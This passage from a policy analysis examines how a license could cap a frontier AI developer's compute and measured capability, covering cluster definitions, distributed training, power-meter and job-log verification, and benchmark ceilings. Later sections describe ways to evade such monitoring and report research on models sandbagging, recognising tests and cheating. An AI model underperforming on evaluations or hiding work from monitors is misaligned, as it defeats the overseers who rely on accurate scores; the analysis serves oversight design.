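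Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' finished models, which they run on their own chips. Under the control test, chips that serve the cloud company's customers wouldn't count toward the licensee's cap, but any capacity the licensee could assign to its own researchers would. The reverse arrangement needs a rule too, because the licensee could lease 20,000 of its chips to another company that trains a model on them and sends back the weights. The license could exclude leased-out chips only if the tenant gives the licensee no models or training data in return.

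Inspecting chips in other countries is harder than counting them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can evade checks based on location or chip shipments by renting data centers in other jurisdictions. A license can cover what an American company does with chips abroad, but it gives American inspectors no right to enter a foreign building. The license could therefore restrict the company to sites whose owners have already agreed to inspections. Using any other site would itself be a breach, so the regulator wouldn't need to prove what the company ran there.

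### What makes a set of chips a cluster

The 2023 US executive order, in force until January 2025, required companies to report large clusters. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, it covered clusters in a single data center with 100-gigabit-per-second networking and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used the same numbers but did not require the chips to be in a single data center.

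A cap that copied the executive order's definition would be easy to evade. The licensee could divide its chips between two neighboring buildings and argue that each was a separate data center, or keep the links between groups of chips just under 100 gigabits a second.

Scher and colleagues define a cluster more broadly. They count chips as one cluster if the chips are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the operator has networked them to perform workloads together. They chose 25 gigabits a second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers.

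The last of these tests is the most useful for a license, because it depends on what the chips do and would catch a joint run over slow links. The location test is too broad. It would count four separate networks of 25,000 chips in one building as a single cluster of 100,000, even if no run ever used more than one network. The license could omit that test and state that all chips contributing to the same model within a set period, such as 90 days, count as one cluster.

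### Training across distant sites

In ordinary training, every chip shares its results with the others after each step, which requires very fast links. With a method called DiLoCo, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Exchanging changes less often and compressing them can reduce the traffic more than a hundredfold.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which no site has to wait for the others. They divided the work among eight groups of chips and trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, which performed about as well as conventionally trained models of the same size. In a longer run on a trillion tokens, a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for conventional training. The method also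 worked with two types of chip in the same run, although the slowest group trailed the fastest by 18%.

Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. By link speed alone, those regions would be separate clusters under both the executive order's definition and the 25-gigabit one.

These runs were small. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3×10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the licensee's cap. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest run of this kind that Rahman found. Participants who could join or leave at any time trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, using 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the cap. The model was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size, but one of these was Meta's Llama 2,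 from 2023.

The amount of compute that distributed training wastes depends mainly on the number of sites. In Rahman's model, infrequent exchanges waste 2% to 10% of the compute and compression about 1%. The largest loss comes from combining copies of the model that have drifted apart, which can leave between 15% and 90% of the compute's value. Overall, a run across two sites keeps about 80% of the value and a run across seven about 60%. Reaching 10^25 FLOP over connections of 100 megabits a second costs about three times as much as it would in one data center. Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, so the estimates for larger runs are extrapolations. They may overstate the loss for a few well-connected sites, since Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss with eight groups.

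Suppose the licensee trains one model on four clusters of 25,000 chips. If separating the clusters caused no loss, the licensee would match a conventional run of 5×10^26 FLOP in 145 days. If it lost 30% of the compute's value, it would need 207 days. A single cluster would take 579 days, so a cluster cap that allows joint runs would do little to limit training.

The cap on training compute holds up better because it applies to operations wherever they happen. At 70% efficiency, a licensee that used its whole allowance of 5×10^26 FLOP would get a model equivalent to one trained conventionally with 3.5×10^26 FLOP.

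The danger is greater when the regulator doesn't know about the sites. Rahman concludes that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using hardware below every proposed monitoring limit, though at a much higher cost. Watching internet traffic probably wouldn't reveal such a run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the sites training the earlier model INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Rahman considers chip tracking, whistleblower programs and limits on unregistered chips and memory more promising. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests limiting memory, or lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but warns that a lower size limit would make tracking more difficult and intrusive.

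*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computing in general. This is a serious objection to a worldwide limit on unknown developers, but a weaker one to a license condition, because the regulator already knows the licensee and can examine its payments and question its staff.

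### The strictest proposal: 16 chips

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. The memory limit is included because some slow chips can hold large models, which makes them useful for distributed training.

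The proposal sets the cutoff at 16 partly because of how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the treaty's training limits. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Few individuals would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Enforcement also influenced the choice. The proposal describes sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably easy too. It describes sites with 1,000 as an uncertain case and says those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. It forbids owners to split up clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

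One critic thinks the limit is far too low. At 50% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform 5×10^26 operations, roughly the number used in the largest recent training runs. Even if training methods became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to train an equally capable model. The critic argues that because existing models have caused no catastrophe, there is little reason to monitor clusters that would need decades to reproduce them.

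The disagreement is mostly about the training limit. The proposal bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller than the critic's figure, and it assumes 8-bit training, which is twice as fast. The low limit also leaves a margin for more efficient training methods, but that margin could disappear quickly. Scher and colleagues point out that if methods become three times as efficient each year, the cluster size that needs monitoring falls threefold each year. A threshold of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year and below one after three. The treaty would therefore also restrict AI research, which a license for one company could hardly do.

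In a license, 16 chips would work better as a reporting threshold than as a cap. The licensee would have to declare every site where it has more than 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two ordinary eight-chip servers. A company with 100,000 chips should already have this information, and the critic's concern about burdening small users wouldn't arise.

### Purchase records, cloud bills and job logs

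Whichever limit the regulator chooses, it needs evidence that the licensee is complying. The last column of this table describes what sources from 2025 and 2026 establish about that evidence.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main source of error | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and inventory records | How many chips the licensee has | Undeclared or rented chips | Yes |
| Cloud bills | How many chip-hours it rented | Rentals in another name | Yes |
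| Job logs | What each chip ran, and for how long | The licensee writes them | Yes |
| Electricity totals | Roughly how much hardware was busy | Energy per operation varies widely | Yes |
| Rapid power readings | Whether chips were training | Disguised training, and other work with a similar pattern | In research |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether the records match the work | Too few people to check every job | Proposed in a federal draft bill |
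| Chips that report their own use | What the chips calculated | Tampering by the operator | Not in a secure form |

**Purchase and inventory records** are useful because so few companies make AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. A regulator could compare sellers' shipment records with the licensee's register. Their proposed treaty would require a register of each chip's type, location, serial number and network links, updated every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't report working chips as broken and keep using them.

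An inspector can check a random sample of the 100,000 chips instead of counting them all. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. This tests only whether the listed chips are where they should be. To find unlisted chips, inspectors would also have to search the buildings and compare the register with the sellers' records.

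**Cloud bills** show the type of chip and the hours rented, but a licensee could rent through a contractor or split a run among several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls this "compute structuring" and expects it to be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that apparently separate customers may be working together. A license doesn't bind cloud providers, but it could require the licensee to rent only from providers that agree to send the licensee's usage records directly to the regulator.

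**Job logs** record which program ran on which chips and when. They are the most informative of these records because they link chip-hours to a particular model and contain the details needed to count its operations, but they are also the easiest to falsify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests using cryptography to make audit trails hard to alter. For example, the licensee could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log. If the licensee later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint.

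Fingerprints can't show whether the original entries were true. To test that, inspectors can choose short segments of a run at random, repeat the calculations from the saved checkpoints, and compare the results. If the licensee had falsified 5% of the segments, repeating 60 randomly chosen segments would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false entry. But repeating the declared work can't reveal undeclared work, so the logs also have to account for all the chips' time.

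In a 92-day quarter, 100,000 chips have about 221 million chip-hours available. If the logs accounted for 97% of them, including idle time, about 6.6 million would be unexplained. That is enough for 9.5×10^24 operations at 40% utilization, or 2% of the cap, and 2.4×10^25 at peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or 5%. The license could count all unexplained hours as training at peak speed. Poor records would then use up more of the licensee's cap, and the regulator would not have to prove how the hours were used.

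### What an electricity meter can show

Assume that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead. The whole fleet then draws 140 megawatts, and the 145-day run lasts 3,480 hours:

100,000 chips × 1.4 kW × 3,480 hours ≈ 490 GWh

Using 490 GWh for 5×10^26 operations works out to about 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If the chips could run at peak speed while drawing the same power, each 16-bit operation would take only 1.4 picojoules, and 490 GWh would be enough for 1.25×10^27 operations. The licensee could then reach its cap with about 195 GWh using 16-bit numbers, or about 97 GWh using 8-bit numbers.

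On these assumptions, a licensee whose sites used less than 97 GWh couldn't have exceeded the cap, because doing so would take at least that much energy. A licensee whose sites used 490 GWh might or might not have exceeded it, so a high total can't prove a violation.

The total also doesn't show whether the fleet was training or running inference, because both use similar arithmetic on the same chips. If the fleet spent those 145 days answering customers' questions at the same power, the meter would record the same 490 GWh. At that power all year, the fleet would use about 1,230 GWh for any mix of the two.

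Even when an inspector knows what work the licensee declared, total energy use leaves a lot of room for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an Nvidia A100 used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the number format. With the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy still varied twofold, largely because of the values the chip was multiplying. The inspector has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, so if the declared work used less energy than the inspector allowed for, the licensee could use the difference for hidden work.

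Hidden work can use only the energy that the inspector can't account for and the time that the declared work leaves free. From these two limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the hidden operations could equal up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for 16-bit work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work could use faster 8-bit numbers. In their tests, they hid operations equal to 0.41 times the 16-bit capacity without raising the energy total above what honest work could have used.

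The upper figure overstates the practical danger because the hidden operations that used the least energy only multiplied zeros. When the researchers ran parts of a real language model, each operation took about five times as much energy. Using that energy figure in their formula lowers the bound from 1.16 to about 0.40. If the same fraction applied to the licensee's fleet over 145 days, the licensee could hide about 5×10^26 operations, the entire cap, within its energy total. The measurements come from individual A100s, so they may not apply exactly to a building full of H100s.

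To lower the bound to 0.059, or about 15% of the licensee's cap over the same period, the inspector would have to rerun the declared work on separate hardware and know how fast the licensee's chips were running. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing that speed from outside is ready to use.

Rapid power readings can also help detect AI training. In a large training run, chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect that rhythm with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Against the most effective disguise, it caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small experiments, that disguise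 also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

All the power data in that study came from simulations, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector. The method also can't count operations, but a regulator could use it to learn which parts of a data center were training and when. If only 50,000 chips were training, and only for 60 days, they could have performed at most 2.6×10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the maximum would be 5.2×10^26, slightly over the cap, so the inspector would still need to know the number format.

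Sensors on individual chips can be more precise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models the classifier hadn't seen. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings in which training episodes are hidden in work declared as serving customers, which is closer to what an inspector would face. Fitting such sensors to 100,000 chips would be a large project, but inspectors could use a few for random checks.

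### Evaluators and chips that report on themselves

An embedded evaluator can investigate activity that can't be explained from metering data alone. Suppose a job logged as "data cleaning" occupied 20,000 chips for a week. At 40% utilization, it could have performed 4.8×10^24 operations, about 1% of the cap. An evaluator with access to the code and the engineers could find out what the job did. No one has measured how often evaluators would miss a false record, and a few people couldn't examine every job at a company this size. They would do best to focus on large jobs, gaps in the logs and reports from employees.

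Other industries already have inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would do a similar job at AI companies.

Chips could eventually do some of the reporting. They already have counters for energy and activity, but the operator controls the software that reads them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cites a study in which such readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. Trustworthy reporting would need protected counters and a way to prove that nobody has altered the software, and Kimpson and colleagues say these don't yet exist.

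Other designs would let a chip help enforce a cap. Rahman describes one in which each chip needs a license that expires unless the authorities renew it, so a regulator could renew only as many as the cap allows. In another, the chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location, and its reply time limits how far it can be from the server. That would help find chips that the licensee had moved without permission.

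Estimates of when such features will be ready vary widely. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought secure monitoring on the chip would take another two to five years to develop, plus time to build new chips or modify old ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites expert views ranging from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A license could require the licensee to install approved monitoring hardware once it becomes available. Until then, the condition has to be enforceable with inventories, logs, external meters and inspectors, or the regulator won't be able to prove a breach.

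## Capping measured capability

A capability cap limits a model's test results, because counting chips and operations doesn't show inspectors what a model can do. Distillation and more efficient training let developers build more capable models under the same compute cap, but they don't loosen a capability cap. The drawback is that the regulator has to rely on imprecise scores that aren't available until much of the training is over, and the licensee who reports them has an incentive to keep them low.

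The license could cap scores on one named test, such as "no model that scores above 65% on benchmark X". It could instead cap a broader measure, either a capability index or a time horizon. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Or the license could limit growth, for example by letting the licensee's best time horizon increase at most fourfold a year. The growth bounds in the SAFE AI Act draft would work that way.

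### A ceiling on one test

Suppose the licensee's new model completes 30 of the 50 tasks in benchmark X, for a score of 60%. That is under the ceiling, but with so few tasks, luck can shift the score a lot. A standard 95% range for the model's underlying success rate runs from 46% to 72%. If the model had completed 600 of 1,000 tasks, the range would be 57% to 63%, and the licensee could show fairly convincingly that it had complied.

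Tests of long, difficult work usually have few tasks because each one is expensive. Testers also need people to attempt the tasks to find out how hard they are. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars.

The license should also name the statistical method. The textbook formula gives uncertainty ranges that are too narrow for small tests. Tasks also often come in related groups, so 50 of them may contain less information than 50 unrelated ones. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that accounts for this grouping.

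A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Saturation is a serious problem for tracking progress over several years, but less so for enforcing a fixed ceiling. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard measures ability precisely within a narrow range and poorly outside it. A regulator needs precision only near the ceiling, so a limit of 65% could work for years, but a limit of 97% would not, because the answer key may be wrong on some of the last few questions.

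Mistakes like that seem to be common. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on eight benchmark reviews by the research group Epoch AI, which verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to assess the other four. A licensee accused of exceeding a ceiling would commission its own review.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An index depends less on any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

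expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known results. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

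The formula also shows how misleading a percentage on a single test can be. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A 90% ceiling on ARC-AGI would stop the licensee at an ECI of about 156, while the same ceiling on WeirdML would allow about 173, almost the current record.

Epoch AI publishes each score with a 90% credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true position relative to the two fixed models. The central figure can also change after publication. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart put it at 166. Neither explains the difference, which could have several causes. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a model's score may shift when results for other models come in, because the calculation uses all the data at once. Epoch also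 changed its statistical method in 2026, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes. The new method treats a perfect score as 99.9%, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that this affects the results.

Fable 5.1 would comply with a ceiling of 165 by one of those figures and breach it by the other. A license can avoid this by fixing the list of benchmarks and each one's difficulty and slope on the day it takes effect. Testers would then estimate only the new model's capability, and results for other companies' models couldn't change that estimate.

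A ceiling on the published index would also miss models that have no score. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%. A licensee that never released a model, or never ran the tests, could truthfully report that it had no model with an ECI above 165. The license therefore has to require a score for every model above some size, whether or not the licensee plans to release it.

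### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures ability in hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the calculation for a set of 228 software tasks. Engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it couldn't get a valid time this way and used an expert's figure. It then runs each AI model on the tasks repeatedly and fits a curve:

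ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the model's ability, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or 2^(α÷β). If α is 5.7 and β is 0.6, with time in minutes, the horizon is 2^9.5 minutes, or about 12 hours. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon is only 2.4 hours, so the license has to specify the success rate as well as the number of hours.

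The error in a measured time horizon can be wide. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly, and experts had guessed how long people would take on many of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

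Even that range leaves out some of the error, because METR treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons without that assumption, and the ranges widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's engineers were consistently faster or slower than typical engineers by as much as individual engineers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

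METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on those with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The models do worse when success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

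A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can take over a 27-hour job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A licensee might cite this to argue that its cap exaggerates the danger. The regulator could answer that it chose the cap based on what earlier models with similar scores could do, and that it uses the hours only as a scale.

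### When the range straddles the ceiling

Suppose the license bans any model with a time horizon above 16 hours, and the licensee's new model gets the same result as Opus 4.6, an estimate of 12 hours with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Neither the regulator nor the licensee can show whether the model exceeds the ceiling. Unless the license specifies which side the uncertainty counts against, each will claim that it counts against the other.

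If later tests had proportionally similar ranges, each rule would stop the licensee at a very different point:

| Rule | What the license compares with 16 hours | Highest estimate that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show a breach | Lower end of the range | 36 hours |
| Best estimate decides | The estimate | 16 hours |
| Licensee must show compliance | Upper end of the range | 2.9 hours |

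The strictest and loosest rules differ more than twelvefold. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about 13 months of progress.

If the regulator has to show a breach, the licensee benefits from poor tests, because a wide range around the estimate makes a breach harder to show. It seems better to make the licensee show compliance and to set the limit accordingly. A regulator content with models like Opus 4.6 could require the upper end of the range to be no more than 66 hours. If better tests narrowed the range around a 12-hour estimate to between 8 and 18 hours, the licensee could build models with estimates of up to 44 hours before the upper end reached the limit. The licensee would then have a reason to pay for more precise tests, much as a nuclear plant has a reason to pay for a better flowmeter.

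The license also has to limit retesting. A model at its ceiling has about an even chance of passing each test, so a licensee that could keep the most favorable of three results would pass about seven times out of eight. Calculating one range from all the results removes that advantage.

### Limiting growth

To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, divide 12 by the number of months and raise 2 to that power. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow 2^(12÷3.6), or about tenfold a year. A limit of fourfold a year permits two doublings, or one every six months. For a licensee that starts at 27 hours:

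| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Fourfold limit | 108 hours | 432 hours |

At the current pace, the licensee would use up its yearly allowance in just over seven months. If the license counted by calendar year, the licensee could quadruple its horizon in December and again in January. To prevent this, the license could require each new model to be compared with the best one the licensee had exactly a year earlier, much as air permits use twelve-month rolling totals.

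The right multiple depends on how fast the industry is advancing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR time horizons* estimates that it grew about threefold a year before 2024, so a fourfold limit would have restrained almost nobody in that period.

Measuring how fast capability grows avoids some of the errors in measuring its level. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are all 30% too high, every time horizon is too long by the same proportion and the growth rate doesn't change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's revised *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added long tasks and removed flawed ones, left the long-run doubling time at 196 days.

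But those are trends across many models, and the license would apply to one company's latest model. If the licensee's starting model were Opus 4.6, with a measured horizon of 12 hours, a fourfold limit would permit 48 hours. That would be ninefold growth if the starting model's true horizon were 5.3 hours, but if it were 66 hours, the licensee would have to build a weaker model than the one it already had. The licensee would also gain from a high score on the old model and a low score on the new one, so the same examiners should test both models together, with the same tools and tasks.

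Some critics doubt that anyone can measure growth in capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. Time horizons may face this objection too, even though hours are a real unit. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They found a steadier relationship at the longer times relevant to a frontier licensee, but the data are weakest for the longest tasks.

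A growth limit could use the ECI instead. Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain means the same anywhere on it. When the index launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, the fourfold limit, which is two doublings, is about ten points a year. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and Fable 5.2 scored 174, so a licensee whose best model was Fable 5.1 would use most of a year's allowance on that one release. A license that accepted either measure would let the licensee choose whichever showed less growth.

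Competent testers can also disagree about whether growth has sped up. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's benchmarking shows a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a version of WeirdML. Laboratories have concentrated on programming and mathematics because software can check the answers. A limit based on those subjects would restrict a licensee more than a limit based on a broader mix of subjects.

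### Testing a model during training

A licensee can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, so a training run can exceed a capability cap unexpectedly. The license can reduce that risk by requiring the licensee to forecast the model's capability before the run begins and test it at set points during training.

Suppose the ceiling is a score of 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The licensee plans to spend 4×10^26 FLOP on pretraining and 0.8×10^26 on reinforcement learning. It forecasts a final score of 161, with a 10% chance of exceeding 165. The license could forbid runs with a forecast chance above 10%. Because the licensee writes the forecasts and wants permission to start, the regulator should compare its past forecasts with the actual scores and require a larger margin below the ceiling if the forecasts were too low.

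Long-range forecasts are too uncertain for this purpose. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their index by three years, they projected a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Forecasting a single training run is easier because the developer knows its own methods and has trained smaller models with them.

Tests halfway through pretraining and at the end would cover the longest stage. The second half doubles the compute used but probably adds only a few points. Ho and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's compute adds 0.12 units on their original scale, or roughly three ECI points. Reinforcement learning is harder to predict and can improve a model quickly, so the licensee should test every week during that stage. A model that has had only pretraining is also bad at following instructions and using tools. Examiners would have to put a copy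 through a short version of the later training before testing it, or the test would greatly understate how capable the model could become.

The license needs a stopping rule for these tests. A simple one would require the licensee to stop and ask for approval whenever its latest score plus its largest recent weekly gain exceeded the ceiling. If the weekly scores were 158, 161 and 163, for example, the largest gain would be three points, so the licensee would have to stop if the ceiling were below 166. The licensee should also pause training while it waits for late results, because a five-day test would otherwise overlap with more than a fifth of the reinforcement learning. The chips could serve customers during the pause.

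More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, five tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A single high score should therefore lead to a pause and a second test before any penalty.

### If a model overshoots

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic AI rules, suggests that companies may need explicit plans for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected". A license could require such a plan and set its minimum contents.

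Stopping the run and reporting the result, say within 24 hours, should be automatic, because neither does much harm if the test turns out to be wrong. Stopping isn't enough, though, because the licensee's researchers could still use the model. The license could require the licensee to seal the weights by encrypting them and giving the regulator part of the key, so that neither could run the model alone. The model's outputs would also have to be sealed, since the licensee could otherwise use them to distill its abilities into a smaller model.

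Deletion is safest against theft, but it destroys evidence that investigators may want, and it can't be undone if a second test shows that the model was under the ceiling. The licensee would also still have the data and the training recipe, and could use them to train the same model again in about 139 days. A regulator could reserve deletion for deliberate overshoots and for models too dangerous to store. In either case, the licensee could go back to its last saved copy that passed, so it would lose weeks of work rather than the whole run.

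The penalty has to leave the licensee better off reporting an overshoot than hiding it. If every overshoot meant deletion and a large fine, the licensee's staff would have good reason to avoid testing carefully. A licensee that filed a reasonable forecast, tested on schedule and reported promptly should lose only the excess capability. One that skipped a test or kept training after a high score should face the full penalty.

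### Getting a true score from a reluctant licensee

Developers normally want high scores, and most safeguards in AI testing are designed to catch exaggerated results. Under a cap, the licensee would like a low score, and it can often get one by not using the model's full abilities during testing.

Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out those abilities. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If it gets ten independent attempts, and software can recognize a correct answer, it will succeed about 97% of the time. A licensee could lawfully report the 30% if the license didn't specify the number of attempts. Even public scores vary in this way. Ho and colleagues note that the outside results in their data generally don't come from one consistent software setup.

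The license should therefore require tests with at least the best tools and the largest inference budget that the licensee's own staff use. Embedded evaluators could check this by watching how researchers work. Better tools may later push an existing model over its ceiling without more training. Making the licensee delete a model that was lawful when its training ended seems harsh, so the license could instead restrict the new tools until the regulator had reviewed the model and tools together.

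**Leaked tests** also have different effects under a cap, because a licensee benefits from a low score. When questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model can answer from memory and its score overstates its ability. A licensee accused of a breach would have reason to argue that this had happened. It could also use leaked questions to train the model to get them wrong. Examiners can check for both by comparing the model's score on the original questions with its score on new ones of the same difficulty. A much higher score on the original questions suggests memorization, and a much lower one suggests tampering.

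**Narrow training** lowers a model's score without any deception. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A licensee could build a model that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else, then keep improving it without exceeding a general ceiling. Existing models already show a milder form of this unevenness. In figures from Lee, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A general ceiling of 165 would therefore prohibit Astra and allow Fable, even though Fable is better at software engineering.

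**Sandbagging**, or deliberate underperformance, can come from the developer or from the model itself. In several experiments, leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. Researchers have also trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while performing normally on others. These results make a low score weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be, though they don't show that models commonly hide their abilities.

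Fine-tuning is probably the most useful check. When researchers trained models to hide an ability, a modest amount of further training on good examples usually restored it. The method is less reliable when examiners have no good examples, which could happen with tasks few people can do. AI Futures Project expects that fine-tuning on AI research tasks, combined with AI auditors that search a company's records for signs of training to underperform, would detect most sandbagging. Nobody has tested this prediction on a company facing a penalty for high scores.

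A licensee could object that fine-tuning had taught the model something new. To test this, examiners can fine-tune a second model whose abilities no one had a reason to hide. If both models score 45% at first, and after the same 300 examples the licensee's model scores 72% and the other scores 50%, the licensee's model almost certainly had some of that ability already. The license could also avoid this question by applying the ceiling to the score after a standard amount of fine-tuning, because anyone who has the weights can recover an ability that returns after 300 examples, whatever the reason it was missing.

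Examiners can also read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model and the tests gave METR more confidence. OpenAI was cooperating voluntarily, but a capped licensee might be less candid, so its license should make a false answer a violation in itself.

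### Public benchmarks, government tests and specific dangers

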